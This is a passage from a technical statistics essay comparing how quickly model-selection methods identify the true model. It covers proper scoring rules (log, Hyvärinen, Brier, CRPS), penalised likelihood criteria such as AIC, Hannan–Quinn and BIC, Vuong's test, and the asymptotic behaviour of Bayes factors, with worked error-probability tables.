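(The formula Diao and colleagues print for this case has a sign error. As printed, it would make the exponent zero at this cut-off, and it contradicts their general result.) The second exponent is never larger than the first, and the two are equal only when μ points along a principal axis of Σ. For two variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.7, a covariance matrix Diao and colleagues use in their experiments, the Hyvärinen rule needs 11% more data when only one variable shifts, and almost twice as much data when the shift is in the worst direction. The rule gives the wrong relative weights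 to the two variables, and changing the cut-off cannot correct this.

### Brier scores, ranked probability scores and the CRPS

If one of two forecasters always issues the true distribution, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, choosing the one with the lower total log score gives the smallest possible sum of error probabilities. Another scoring rule can give a larger sum, and how much larger depends on the forecasts.

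The Brier score of a forecast for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as one or zero. Suppose one forecaster always gives an event a probability of 1% and another always gives it 10%. The second gets the better average Brier score if the event happens in more than 5.5% of cases, and the better average log score if it happens in more than 4.0%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes by adding up the Brier scores for the events "the outcome is at most t" over all values of t.

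| Candidates | Score | Exponent when the first is true | Exponent when the second is true | Data needed, relative to log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) and N(0,4) | Log | 0.117 | 0.117 | 1 |
| | Hyvärinen | 0.065 | 0.158 | 1.8 |
| | CRPS | 0.146 | 0.066 | 1.8 |
| Probabilities 1% and 10% | Log | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 1 |
| | Brier | 0.050 | 0.013 | 1.9 |

The CRPS too often selects the narrower distribution, which is the opposite of the Hyvärinen score's mistake. A measurement of 6 is almost impossible under N(0,1) and raises the log likelihood ratio in favour of N(0,4) by 12.8, but a single measurement can never change the CRPS difference by more than 0.56. Three measurements near zero are enough to cancel the effect of the 6 on the CRPS difference. The CRPS does much better for N(0,1) against N(μ,1) with small μ, where its exponent is 3/π, or 95%, of the log score's, so it needs about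 5% more data.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, tested this kind of selection by simulation, comparing the log score, the Brier score and the ranked probability score (RPS). The RPS is a relative of the CRPS for ordered categories. For a football match, it compares the forecast with the outcome on two events: a home win, and a home win or draw. Its supporters like that it gives credit for probability placed on outcomes close to the one that occurred.

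Wheatcroft's first experiment used five pairs of forecasts from an earlier paper that recommended the ranked probability score. For each match, a random draw decided which forecast of the pair was the true distribution. A perfect forecaster always issued that forecast, while a second forecaster issued the other. He then estimated how often each scoring rule gave the perfect forecaster the better score after n matches. The log score did best overall, although the differences were small for some pairs.

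The clearest contrast came from a pair that gave home, draw and away probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% in one forecast and 60%, 15% and 25% in the other. The log and Brier scores performed about equally well, and the ranked probability score was distinctly worse. A calculation confirms this. For this pair the log and Brier differences are exactly proportional, so the two scores always favour the same forecast. The ranked probability score has an exponent of 0.0079, compared with 0.0128 for the other two, so it needs about 1.6 times as many matches. A home win is no evidence for either forecast, since both gave it 60%, but the ranked probability score still gives a better score to the one that put less probability on an away win. This adds a lot of noise because 60% of matches end in home wins.

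For the pair 35%, 30%, 35% and 60%, 30%, 10%, the log score did worse than the other two scores at very small n, which seems to contradict the lemma. The likely reason is that both forecasts give a draw a 30% probability, so their log scores are tied after a single drawn match. If a tie counts as a failure, the log score identifies the perfect forecaster 47.5% of the time at n = 1, compared with 62.5% for the other two scores. Breaking ties at random raises the log score's rate to 62.5% as well.

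In his second experiment, Wheatcroft used bookmakers' odds from 39,343 real matches. He drew a true distribution from these at random, simulated an outcome from it, and paired the distribution with a false forecast whose probabilities differed from the true ones by less than 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1 on average. At the two smallest limits, the log score beat the Brier score, which beat the ranked probability score. At the two larger limits, the log score still tended to do significantly better than the other two, which were generally indistinguishable. Wheatcroft thinks the log score did better because it uses only the probability of the outcome that occurred. The lemma explains this more directly, because differences in log score are log likelihood ratios.

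Scoring only some of the outcomes can do far more damage than choosing a less efficient score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations and compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always 2.5 too high. Over all observations, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Over the largest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. More data would make this wrong choice more certain. Some proper scores give extra weight to extreme outcomes without this defect, but Lerch and colleagues argue from the Neyman–Pearson lemma that tests based on the unweighted log score should be better at telling forecasters apart.

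### Lele's optimality result

In 2004 the statistician Subhash Lele generalized the likelihood ratio to what he called evidence functions, which use the data to estimate how much further one model is from the truth than another. Each measure of distance between distributions gives a different evidence function, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the log likelihood ratio.

Lele's lemma, as Dennis and colleagues state it, is that in large samples the likelihood ratio has the highest probability of producing strong evidence for the true model, meaning a ratio above a fixed threshold such as 8 or 32. They describe the proof as combining the Neyman–Pearson lemma with Fisher's lower bound on the variance of an estimator. In *Entropy, Statistical Evidence, and Scientific Inference*, Taper, Ponciano and Dennis (2022) make the stronger claim that, if the models are correctly specified, evidence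 functions based on other divergences are less likely to identify the correct model "at every given sample size".

The stronger version can't be right for each model separately if the Hyvärinen difference counts as an evidence function. When N(0,4) is true and n = 20, the Hyvärinen rule selects it 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the likelihood ratio. Larger samples don't reverse this, because the Hyvärinen rule has the larger error exponent when N(0,4) is true. The rule's selections don't depend on the unit of measurement, but the value of the difference does. It could therefore be disqualified as an evidence function, since Taper and colleagues want evidence functions to be unaffected by changes of scale. Even so, the example shows that the likelihood ratio isn't the best selection rule for each model separately.

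For two fixed distributions P and Q, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that, at every sample size, choosing the one with the higher likelihood identifies the true distribution at least as often as any other rule, averaged over the two. The lemma also applies to a rule that declares strong evidence for Q when the likelihood ratio of Q to P exceeds a threshold. Any other rule that declares strong evidence for Q more often when Q is true must also do so more often when P is true.

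### When neither distribution is true

These optimality results all assume that the data came from P or Q. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* notes that the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives no guidance when the data came from neither, and *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) cautions that likelihood ratio rules aren't guaranteed to be optimal when the two distributions aren't fully known. This is a serious objection because real data rarely follow either candidate exactly.

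When neither candidate is true, the likelihood ratio eventually favours the one with the higher expected log likelihood, or equivalently the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Zhang (2009) shows this from the law of large numbers in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*. But convergence can be much slower than when one candidate is true. Dennis and colleagues consider candidate success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5 when the true probability is 0.65, which makes 0.75 slightly the better model. The higher-likelihood rule selects 0.75 when the observed frequency is above 0.631. The error exponent would be 0.035 if 0.75 were true, but it is 0.0008 when the truth is 0.65, so the rule needs about 44 times as much data. By a normal approximation, it selects the worse model 34% of the time at n = 100 and 10% of the time at n = 1,000.

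A test that holds one error rate at a nominal 5% does worse. Dennis and colleagues show that if 0.75 is the null hypothesis, the probability of wrongly rejecting it in favour of 0.5 rises towards one as n grows. The same approximation gives about 73% for n = 100 and 93% for n = 200. The test rejects 0.75 because the data are unusual for it, without checking whether 0.5 fits them any better.

When neither candidate is true, different scores can also select different models. If the data come from N(0,1.7), the log score eventually selects N(0,1) and the Hyvärinen score eventually selects N(0,4), because the variance of 1.7 lies between their cut-offs. Each score selects the distribution that is closer to the truth by its own measure of distance. Since there is no true model to find here, the scores can't be compared on how fast they find it, and the choice between scores has to depend on what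 the model is for.

Outliers are a common reason for both candidates to be slightly wrong. Hans and Peruggia simulated 100 time series of 101 values each from a model with noise variance 1, and compared that model with a rival that had noise variance 4 and weaker dependence on the previous value. Both scores selected the right model every time. This is expected even though the Hyvärinen score is less efficient, because for independent data with these variances its error probability at n = 100 is only about 0.013%. Hans and Peruggia then added 7 to a single value in each series. Both scores now chose the wrong model in 10 series, and the Hyvärinen score alone did so in another 40. The true model forecasts both the outlier and the next value badly, which raises its average squared forecast error from 1 to about 1.6, almost exactly the Hyvärinen cut-off.

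The CRPS would be much less affected by a gross error. If 7 is added to one of 100 independent measurements from N(0,1), the log score selects N(0,4) over N(0,1) in about 4% of samples, the Hyvärinen score in about 28%, and the CRPS in fewer than three in a million. The CRPS limits the influence of any single measurement, which protects against gross errors but makes it less efficient when N(0,4) is exactly true. Wheatcroft suggests that a score's efficiency with a perfect forecaster should tell us something about how well it uses information in general. That is reasonable when the candidates are nearly right, but a less efficient score can be safer when some of the data are bad.

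## Maximised likelihood ratios with a penalty for parameters

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to two fixed distributions, but M1 has an unknown θ. Plugging in the best-fitting value gives a log likelihood ratio of z²/2, which almost always favours M1, even when M0 is true.

When one model is nested in another, the larger model's maximised likelihood can't be lower than the smaller one's, because the larger model includes every distribution in the smaller one. Log scores don't help if we score each model on the same data we used to fit it, because the difference between those scores is the log of the maximised likelihood ratio. A useful rule has to select the larger model only when it fits better by some margin, and the size of that margin determines how fast the rule finds the true model.

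### How much a useless parameter improves the fit

When M0 is true, z is standard normal, so twice the log of the maximised likelihood ratio, which equals z², has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The sum of the squares of p independent standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, and its mean is p.

In 1938 Samuel Wilks proved a similar result for nested models in general. If the smaller model is true and n is large, twice the log of the maximised likelihood ratio approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. Near its peak the log likelihood is almost quadratic in the parameters, so each superfluous parameter behaves much like θ in M1. It raises the maximised log likelihood by about ½ on average, whether n is 100 or 1,000,000.

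Wilks's theorem requires that the true parameter value not be on the edge of the allowed range. If M1 only allowed θ ≥ 0, the best-fitting θ would be zero in half of all samples from M0, and the overfitting error at any positive threshold would be half as large. The theorem also requires that different parameter values give different distributions. *Asymptotic Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for General Hidden Markov Models* (2018) gives N(θ₁+θ₂, 1) as a model that violates this, because the data depend only on the sum.

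### AIC, Hannan–Quinn and BIC

Suppose the larger model has p extra parameters, and a rule selects it when

2 · log(maximised likelihood ratio) > p · c(n).

Here c(n) is the threshold per extra parameter. By Wilks's theorem, the probability of an overfitting error is close to the probability that a chi-squared variable with p degrees of freedom exceeds p·c(n). For M0 and M1 this is exact, and the rule selects M1 when z² > c(n). Three well-known rules differ only in their thresholds:

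- The Akaike information criterion (AIC, 1973) uses c(n) = 2.
- The Hannan–Quinn criterion (1979) uses c(n) = 2 log log n.
- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC, 1978) uses c(n) = log n, which comes from averaging the likelihood over a prior.

Akaike's threshold is based on how well a model predicts new data. A fitted model looks better on the data used to fit it than on new data, and the 2018 paper on hidden Markov models shows that the maximised log likelihood is therefore too high by about one per parameter. Compared with the true distribution in M1, the fitted θ gives the original data a log likelihood that is ½ higher on average, and gives a new sample of the same size one that is ½ lower. Correcting for the difference means subtracting one unit of log likelihood per parameter, or two after doubling.

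This correction doesn't prevent overfitting. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) explains that AIC includes a superfluous parameter whenever doing so raises the maximised log likelihood by more than one. *Model selection in High-Dimensions* gives the probability of this as 0.16. The table compares the three rules when M0 is true.

| n | AIC | Hannan–Quinn | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
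| 10,000 | 15.7% | 3.5% | 0.24% |
| 1,000,000 | 15.7% | 2.2% | 0.02% |

AIC isn't consistent, because its overfitting error rate stays the same as the sample size n grows. Hannan–Quinn and BIC are both consistent, but BIC is much faster. Its overfitting error rate falls below 1% at about n = 760, whereas Hannan–Quinn's does so at about n = 1 trillion.

With two extra parameters, the overfitting error is exp(−2) ≈ 13.5% for AIC, 1/(log n)² for Hannan–Quinn and 1/n for BIC, because a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds x with probability exp(−x/2). With one extra parameter, Hannan–Quinn's error falls slightly faster than 1/log n and BIC's slightly faster than 1/√n. None of the three rules has a positive error exponent for overfitting.

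### Two rules with the same rate can still differ

Several variants of BIC add a constant to the threshold or subtract one. Nguyen and Hirose (2026), in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, list three of them and note that all are asymptotically equivalent to BIC. Their overfitting errors for M0 and M1 are still far apart:

| Rule | Threshold c(n) | Overfitting at n = 100 | Overfitting at n = 10,000 |
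|---|---|---|---|
| Bozdogan's consistent AIC | log n + 1 | 1.8% | 0.14% |
| BIC | log n | 3.2% | 0.24% |
| Haughton's BIC | log(n/2π) | 9.6% | 0.66% |
| Sclove's adjusted BIC | log((n+2)/24) | 22.9% | 1.4% |

Sclove's rule is consistent, but at n = 100 it overfits more often than AIC. Its threshold is almost the same as BIC's for a sample 24 times smaller, so it needs about 24 times as much data as BIC to make overfitting equally rare. The polynomial rate does not reflect this difference because it is the same for all four rules. The rules with lower thresholds do, however, miss fewer real effects.

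### Which thresholds are consistent

The 2018 paper on hidden Markov models, following earlier work by Sin and White, gives two conditions that are together enough for consistency, namely that the threshold c(n) grows without bound and that it grows more slowly than n.

The first condition is needed because the chi-squared distribution doesn't change with n, so a bounded threshold leaves a fixed chance of overfitting. The second prevents the penalty from outweighing real effects. With c(n) = 0.01n, for example, the rule selects M1 only when the sample mean is outside ±0.1. The probability of overfitting then falls exponentially with n, but if θ = 0.05, the probability of wrongly selecting M0 approaches one.

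These conditions concern the probability of an error at each sample size. A stronger property, almost sure consistency, concerns a single stream of data that keeps growing. It requires that, with probability one, the rule eventually selects the true model and never changes its choice again. (Statisticians also call this strong consistency.)

To have this property, the threshold must exceed the largest values that z² reaches as the data accumulate. By the law of the iterated logarithm, when M0 is true, z² rises above 2a·log log n infinitely often for any a below one, but only finitely often for any a above one. AIC therefore returns to the wrong model infinitely often. The 2018 paper proves the same for hidden Markov models, in which the data depend on an unobserved state that changes over time.

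A rough calculation shows where log log n comes from. z changes mostly on the scale of doublings of n, so each doubling gives roughly one fresh chance of an overfitting error. After k doublings, log n is proportional to k, and with the threshold 2a·log log n the chance of an error is about 1/k^a, ignoring factors that change more slowly. If a is above one, these chances have a finite sum, so the errors eventually stop, but if a = 1 the sum is infinite and the errors keep coming back. Under BIC the chance is roughly 2^(−k/2), so its sum is finite.

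The usual Hannan–Quinn threshold has a = 1, exactly on the boundary. The overview *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) describes it as the smallest penalty that guarantees strong consistency, but also notes that no penalty of 2 log log n per parameter or less is strongly consistent. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (van der Pas and Grünwald, 2014) states more precisely that the criterion is strongly consistent when the multiplier a is greater than one.

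This distinction matters little at realistic sample sizes. Raising a from 1 to 1.01 makes the Hannan–Quinn criterion almost surely consistent, but at n = 1,000,000 it only lowers the overfitting error from 2.2% to 2.1%. Someone choosing a rule for a particular data set will learn more from each rule's error probabilities.

### Missing a real effect

If the true mean is θ > 0, z has mean θ√n and variance 1. A rule underfits when z lies between −√c(n) and √c(n). Apart from a negligible contribution from the lower end, the probability of this is

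P( standard normal < √c(n) − θ√n ).

If c(n) grows more slowly than n, √c(n) is eventually tiny compared with θ√n, so the probability has error exponent θ²/2 for AIC, Hannan–Quinn and BIC. Stein's lemma gives the same exponent for a test of N(0,1) against N(θ,1) with θ known, so having to estimate θ doesn't reduce the exponent.

The probabilities themselves differ considerably. For θ = 0.5 they are:

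| n | AIC | Hannan–Quinn | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.9% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 0.017% | 0.057% | 0.22% |
| 200 | 8 × 10^(−9) | 8 × 10^(−8) | 9 × 10^(−7) |

BIC's underfitting error is 13 times AIC's at n = 100 and 120 times AIC's at n = 200. The ratio keeps growing although the exponents are equal, because the threshold multiplies the error by about exp(θ·√(n·c(n))). This factor grows without bound, but more slowly than any exponential in n. Even at n = 10,000, minus the log of the error, divided by n, is 0.119 for AIC and 0.111 for BIC, below the limit of 0.125.

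In terms of data, the gap is modest. To bring the underfitting error below 1% at θ = 0.5, AIC needs 56 measurements, Hannan–Quinn 65 and BIC 78. By contrast, Hannan–Quinn needs more than a billion times as much data as BIC to bring the overfitting error below 1%. For a fixed effect of this size, BIC gives up little to get a much faster decline in overfitting. (The comparison changes when the effect shrinks as n grows.)

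In a small sample, the choice is less clear. At n = 25, the overfitting and underfitting errors add up to 30% for AIC, 29% for Hannan–Quinn and 31% for BIC, so the rules mainly differ in which error they make. At n = 100, the totals are 15.7%, 8.1% and 3.4%, and nearly all of each total comes from overfitting.

### Tests at a fixed level

A likelihood ratio test at level α uses the threshold that a chi-squared variable exceeds with probability α. With one extra parameter and α = 5%, the threshold is 3.84. When the models differ by one parameter, AIC is a likelihood ratio test at a fixed level of 15.7%, so it is inconsistent for the same reason as any test at a fixed level.

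BIC is a likelihood ratio test whose level falls as n grows. For one extra parameter, its threshold passes 3.84, the 5% critical value, at n = 47, so in smaller samples BIC selects the larger model more readily than a 5% test does. Hannan–Quinn does the same until n is about 920.

The probability that AIC chooses the larger model when the smaller one is true also depends on how many parameters the larger model adds at once. It is 7.5% for five extra parameters and 2.9% for ten, because the average of ten squared standard normal variables is less likely to exceed 2 than a single one is. If the analyst can include or leave out each of ten useless parameters separately, AIC includes at least one 82% of the time, assuming their estimates are independent. BIC does so 2.4% of the time when n = 10,000.

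### Models that aren't nested

Non-nested models can still share some distributions. Chib and Kuffner call such models overlapping, and call models with no distribution in common strictly non-nested. Shao and colleagues compared two overlapping models, N(θ,1) with unknown mean and N(0,v) with unknown variance, which share only N(0,1).

Each of these models has one parameter, so the penalties cancel and AIC, Hannan–Quinn and BIC all select the better-fitting model. If the data come from N(1,1), the closest distribution in the other model is N(0,2), and the probability of selecting the wrong model has exponent 0.161. If the data come from N(0,5), the exponent is 0.229.

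Both error probabilities therefore fall exponentially. In nested models, the probability of overfitting falls only polynomially when both models are true, because only the penalty favours the smaller one. If exactly one of two non-nested models is true and the other can't approximate it arbitrarily well, the log likelihood ratio grows in proportion to n, so a penalty of order log n is too small to affect the exponent, even if the models have different numbers of parameters.

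The two models can also be equally close to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The econometrician Quang Vuong built a test around this possibility in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989). His null hypothesis is that the models are equally close, and the alternatives are that one or the other is closer. Neither model has to be true. For non-nested models, the test fits both, takes the difference in log likelihood for each measurement, and computes

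V = (sum of the differences) / (√n · standard deviation of the differences).

If the models are equally close but their closest distributions differ, V is approximately standard normal. A test at the 5% level selects one model when V exceeds 1.96, the other when V is below −1.96, and neither otherwise.

Consistent selection rules handle such ties badly. Nguyen and Hirose point out that, when two equally good models have different closest distributions, the difference in log likelihood typically fluctuates by an amount of order √n, which is too large for a log n penalty to control. Suppose the data come from N(0,1), and the candidates are the single distribution N(0.5,1) and the model containing N(θ,1) for every θ ≤ −0.5. Both candidates are wrong by the same amount, so we want the rule to select the one without a free parameter. BIC selects the larger model in 41% of samples at n = 100 and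 in 48% at n = 10,000, and this share approaches 50% as n grows. Vuong's test chooses neither model in about 95% of samples.

A much heavier penalty would settle the tie in favour of the simpler model. *PanIC* (2023) proves consistency under very general conditions, but requires a penalty that grows faster than √n on the scale of the total log likelihood. In ordinary problems, a rule with such a heavy penalty needs far more data to detect a real effect. With a penalty of √n·log n per parameter, a rule choosing between M0 and M1 would need about n = 4,500 to detect θ = 0.5 in half of all samples, while BIC needs n = 9.

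Nguyen and Hirose show that the lighter BIC penalty is enough when the best models have the same closest distributions and the expected log likelihood falls at least quadratically around them. They prove this for factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many observed variables with a few unobserved factors. Wilks's theorem can fail there because an unnecessary factor leaves some parameters undetermined, but BIC still almost surely finds the smallest number of factors that gives the best approximation.

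The ±1.96 cut-offs for Vuong's test do not apply when the distribution closest to the truth is the same in both models. For example, if the data come from N(0,1), the models N(θ,1) and N(0,v) both contain the truth, and the standard deviation in the denominator of V shrinks towards zero. Twice the log of the maximised likelihood ratio then behaves like the difference between two independent chi-squared variables. Vuong showed that, in general, the limiting distribution in this situation is that of a weighted sum of chi-squared variables.

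His remedy, described in *Testing non-nested structural equation models* (2014), has two steps. The analyst first tests whether the differences in log likelihood vary at all, and compares the fit of the models only if they do. This preliminary step can significantly distort the error rate of the whole procedure, according to *Model Selection for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023). In *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models*, Liao and Shi (2020) developed a version that needs no preliminary test and has the correct error rate in large samples for nested, overlapping and strictly non-nested models.

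*J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (2026) observes that Vuong's null hypothesis is false when exactly one model is true. The 5% level is then not the chance of picking the wrong model, which is far smaller in large samples. The test's main drawback is that it sometimes makes no choice. For data from N(1,1) and the two one-parameter models above, V is centred on about 1.8 at n = 10, so the test makes no choice in roughly half of all samples. At n = 100, V is centred on about 5.7, and the test almost always selects the true model.

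The 2026 paper also points out that Vuong's test can't reveal that both models are wrong, since a large V only means that one of them is closer to the truth. The paper's alternative tests whether a particular model is correct. It simulates data from the fitted model to find how large the log likelihood difference should be if that model were true, then compares the observed difference with this value.

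## Bayes factors and their unequal rates

A Bayes factor needs no separate penalty for extra parameters, because averaging the likelihood over the prior already penalizes the larger model. This penalty is close to BIC's, so evidence for M0 builds up much more slowly than evidence for M1.

### The running example with a prior of any width

Give θ the prior N(0,τ²), so that τ sets how large the mean is likely to be under M1. If M0 is true, z has the distribution N(0,1). Under M1, z is the sum of θ√n, which has variance nτ² under the prior, and noise with variance 1, so its distribution is N(0, 1+nτ²). The Bayes factor in favour of M0 is the ratio of these two densities at the observed z:

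√(1+nτ²) · exp( −(z²/2) · nτ²/(1+nτ²) ).

With τ = 1, this is the reciprocal of the Bayes factor B from the first section. If M0 is true, z² averages 1 at every sample size, so the exponential part barely changes and the Bayes factor in favor of M0 grows like √n. If the true mean is a nonzero θ, z² is close to nθ². The exponential part then falls roughly like exp(−nθ²/2), which soon outweighs the square root.

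The Bayes factor in favour of M0 can't exceed √(1+nτ²), even if the sample mean is exactly zero. For τ = 1, this limit is about 10 at n = 100 and 100 at n = 10,000. Evidence for M1 has no such limit. If θ = 0.5 and z equals its expected value, the Bayes factor favours M1 by about 24,000 to one at n = 100 and by 4.5 billion to one at n = 200.

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, call a Bayes factor between 20 and 150 strong evidence and a larger one very strong. The table shows roughly how many measurements are needed for half of all samples to reach these levels when τ = 1.

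| True distribution | Bayes factor of 20 for the true model | Bayes factor of 150 for the true model |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 630 | 35,000 |
| N(0.5,1) | 40 | 58 |
| N(0.1,1) | 1,320 | 1,750 |

Raising the Bayes factor from 20 to 150 takes 56 times as much data when M0 is true, but only 18 more measurements when θ = 0.5. If the true effect is small, as in the last row, strong evidence for M1 can require more data than strong evidence for M0 would if M0 were true.

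### Why evidence for M0 builds up slowly

M1 includes values of θ so close to zero that they fit the data about as well as zero does. With n measurements, the values that fit well lie within a few multiples of 1/√n of the sample mean. When M0 is true, nearly all of M1's marginal likelihood comes from this range, whose prior probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so M1 loses support only at that rate.

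When θ = 0.5, M0 cannot adjust its forecast, so it makes the same wrong forecast every time. Each measurement therefore multiplies its likelihood relative to the true distribution by about the same factor on average.

*A Bayesian One-Sample Test for the Mean of Functional Data* (2026) gives the same explanation for a test of whether the mean of a sample of curves is zero. It also notes that, by Stein's lemma, no consistent test can improve on the exponential rate under the alternative. For M0 and M1, the Bayes factor attains the best possible exponent, θ²/2.

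*Shared kernel Bayesian screening* (2013) finds the same two rates in a different problem and calls the asymmetry reasonable, since the null hypothesis is much more precise than the alternative. This is a fair defence of ordinary priors. M1 would also produce a sample mean near zero if θ were small, so such a mean should count only weakly against M1. However, *On Bayes factor functions* gives faster rates under M0 for priors whose density is zero at the null value.

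### From Bayes factors to error probabilities

At even prior odds, the Bayes factor selects M1 when

z² > (1 + 1/(nτ²)) · log(1+nτ²).

With τ = 1, the two error probabilities are as follows.

| n | Overfitting error | Underfitting error, θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1% | 20% |
| 200 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 400 | 1.4% | 0.019% |
| 800 | 0.97% | 2 × 10^(−9) |
| 10,000 | 0.24% | 2 × 10^(−160) |

The probability of missing a real effect starts out higher than the probability of overfitting, but it falls faster as n grows. At n = 100 the rule misses an effect of 0.3 in a fifth of samples, and overfitting becomes the more common error only beyond about n = 200.

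*A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approximation for the overfitting error that Dennis Lindley derived in 1957. For M0 and M1 it is about 0.8/(τ·√(n·log n)), which gives 3.7% at n = 100 and 0.26% at n = 10,000 when τ = 1. The extra factor √(log n) explains why the overfitting error fell by a factor of 13 between these sample sizes while the posterior probability of M1 fell by a factor of only about 10.

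Datta and colleagues also derive the threshold for any smooth prior with positive density w at θ = 0. In large samples, the rule selects M1 when z² exceeds approximately

log n − log(2πw²) + 2·log(prior odds on M0).

The leading term is log n for every such prior. The other terms are constants but can be large. For example, prior odds of ten to one in favor of M0 raise the threshold by 4.6, as much as a hundredfold increase in n does.

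The Bayes factor minimizes the sum of the overfitting error and the underfitting error averaged over the prior. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which applies because averaging over the prior turns M1 into a single distribution for the data.

The underfitting error falls exponentially in n for each fixed θ, but its average over the prior falls only like √(log n / n), because at any n the prior gives some probability to effects too small to detect. With τ = 1, the average is 17% at n = 100 and 2.4% at n = 10,000.

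The threshold that Datta and colleagues describe as balancing the two kinds of risk does so only at the margin, meaning that a small change in it raises one error by as much as it lowers the other. In large samples, the average underfitting error is still larger than the overfitting error by a factor of about log n, and at n = 10,000 it is ten times as large.

### The Laplace approximation and the origin of BIC

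For most models, the marginal likelihood has no closed form, but Laplace's method approximates it well in large samples. For a model with one parameter, the method has three steps.

1. Near its peak at the best-fitting value, replace the log likelihood with a quadratic, log(maximised likelihood) − ½nI·(θ − best fit)². Here I measures how sharply the log likelihood curves per measurement. In M1, I = 1.
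2. Treat the prior density as constant over the peak, which is narrow when n is large, and take it outside the integral.
3. Integrate the remaining bell-shaped curve. Its area is √(2π/(nI)).

The logarithm of the marginal likelihood is then approximately

log(maximised likelihood) − ½·log n + ½·log(2π/I) + log(prior density at the best fit).

Each additional parameter contributes another −½·log n. If M1 has p more parameters than M0, subtracting the two approximations gives

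log B ≈ log(maximised likelihood ratio) − (p/2)·log n + a bounded term.

The bounded term contains the prior densities and the curvatures. *Bayesian Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Adaptive Shrinkage* (2025) lists the main conditions for this expansion. The best-fitting values must lie inside the parameter space, the log likelihoods must be smooth with nondegenerate curvature, and the priors must be continuous and positive near the estimates.

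Dropping the bounded term leaves BIC. Gideon Schwarz derived it rigorously in 1978 for a class of exponential families that includes normal models like M1.

According to Kass and Raftery, the relative error of the Laplace approximation shrinks like 1/n, but the error from dropping the bounded term generally doesn't vanish. For the three measurements 1, 2 and 0, the exact Bayes factor in favour of M1 is 1.54, the Laplace approximation gives 1.57, and BIC gives 2.59. If M0 were true, more data would bring BIC's value closer to the exact Bayes factor, but only because τ = 1. With τ = 10, BIC's value would stay about ten times too large even as the data grew. Both BIC's value and the exact Bayes factor would still converge to zero and eventually select M0.

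BIC works well with τ = 1 because this prior carries as much information about θ as one measurement does. Kass and Raftery call BIC a reasonable approximation for anyone willing to use such a prior as a standard reference.

They also warn that n isn't always the number of rows in the data set. It should count the observations that contribute to the curvature of the log likelihood. They cite work in survival analysis that uses the number of deaths. With 1,000 patients and 50 deaths, the penalty would then be log 50 = 3.9 per parameter, compared with 6.9 if n were the number of patients.

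### Likelihoods, priors and posteriors

Chib and Kuffner study the same penalty through an exact identity. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density at any parameter value is the likelihood times the prior density, divided by the marginal likelihood. Solving for the marginal likelihood and comparing two models gives

log B = log ratio of likelihoods + log ratio of prior densities − log ratio of posterior densities.

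The identity holds at any parameter values, so we can use the best-fitting ones. M0 has no parameters, so only M1 contributes a prior and a posterior density. With τ = 1 and z = 1, the terms are:

| n | Log likelihood ratio | Log prior density | Minus log posterior density | log B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | −0.92 | −1.39 | −1.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | −0.92 | −3.69 | −4.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | −0.92 | −5.99 | −6.41 |

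Only the posterior term changes appreciably. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows, so its peak must rise. The peak's height grows like √n, which produces the ½·log n penalty.

Chib and Kuffner conclude that the Bayes factor's consistency typically comes from the posterior term. That is right when both models are true, because the likelihood ratio then stays bounded. They treat the ratio as bounded in general, but it grows with n when only M1 is true and θ is fixed. If θ = 0.5, the log likelihood ratio averages about 13 at n = 100 and 1,250 at n = 10,000, while the posterior term is almost the same as in the table. The Bayes factor then selects M1 because of the likelihood ratio.

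### Models that aren't nested

Dawid and Musio quote a general expansion that Dawid published in 2011. Let K₁ and K₂ be the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the true distribution to the closest distribution in each of two models. If the first model is closer, the log Bayes factor in its favour is

n·(K₂ − K₁) + random fluctuations of order √n.

In the earlier example with models N(θ,1) and N(0,v) and data from N(1,1), K₁ is zero and K₂ is 0.35. To leading order, the log Bayes factor is about 35 at n = 100, with a standard deviation of 6, and about 350 at n = 1,000, with a standard deviation of 19. Multiplying n by 100 multiplies the log Bayes factor by about 100 but its standard deviation by only 10, so errors in either direction soon become rare.

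If both models contain the true distribution, the terms of order n and √n disappear. The log Bayes factor in favour of the first model is then

½·(d₂ − d₁)·log(n/(2πe)) + a constant that depends on the priors + a bounded random term,

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of parameters. This is the slow, logarithmic growth of the running example. Nesting matters less than whether both models are true.

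Chatterjee, Maitra and Bhattacharya (2017), in *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors*, prove that log B divided by n converges to the difference in divergence per observation, even for dependent data and when no model is true. Their example is a time series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus noise. One model restricts ρ to values strictly between −1 and 1, and the other to values outside that range.

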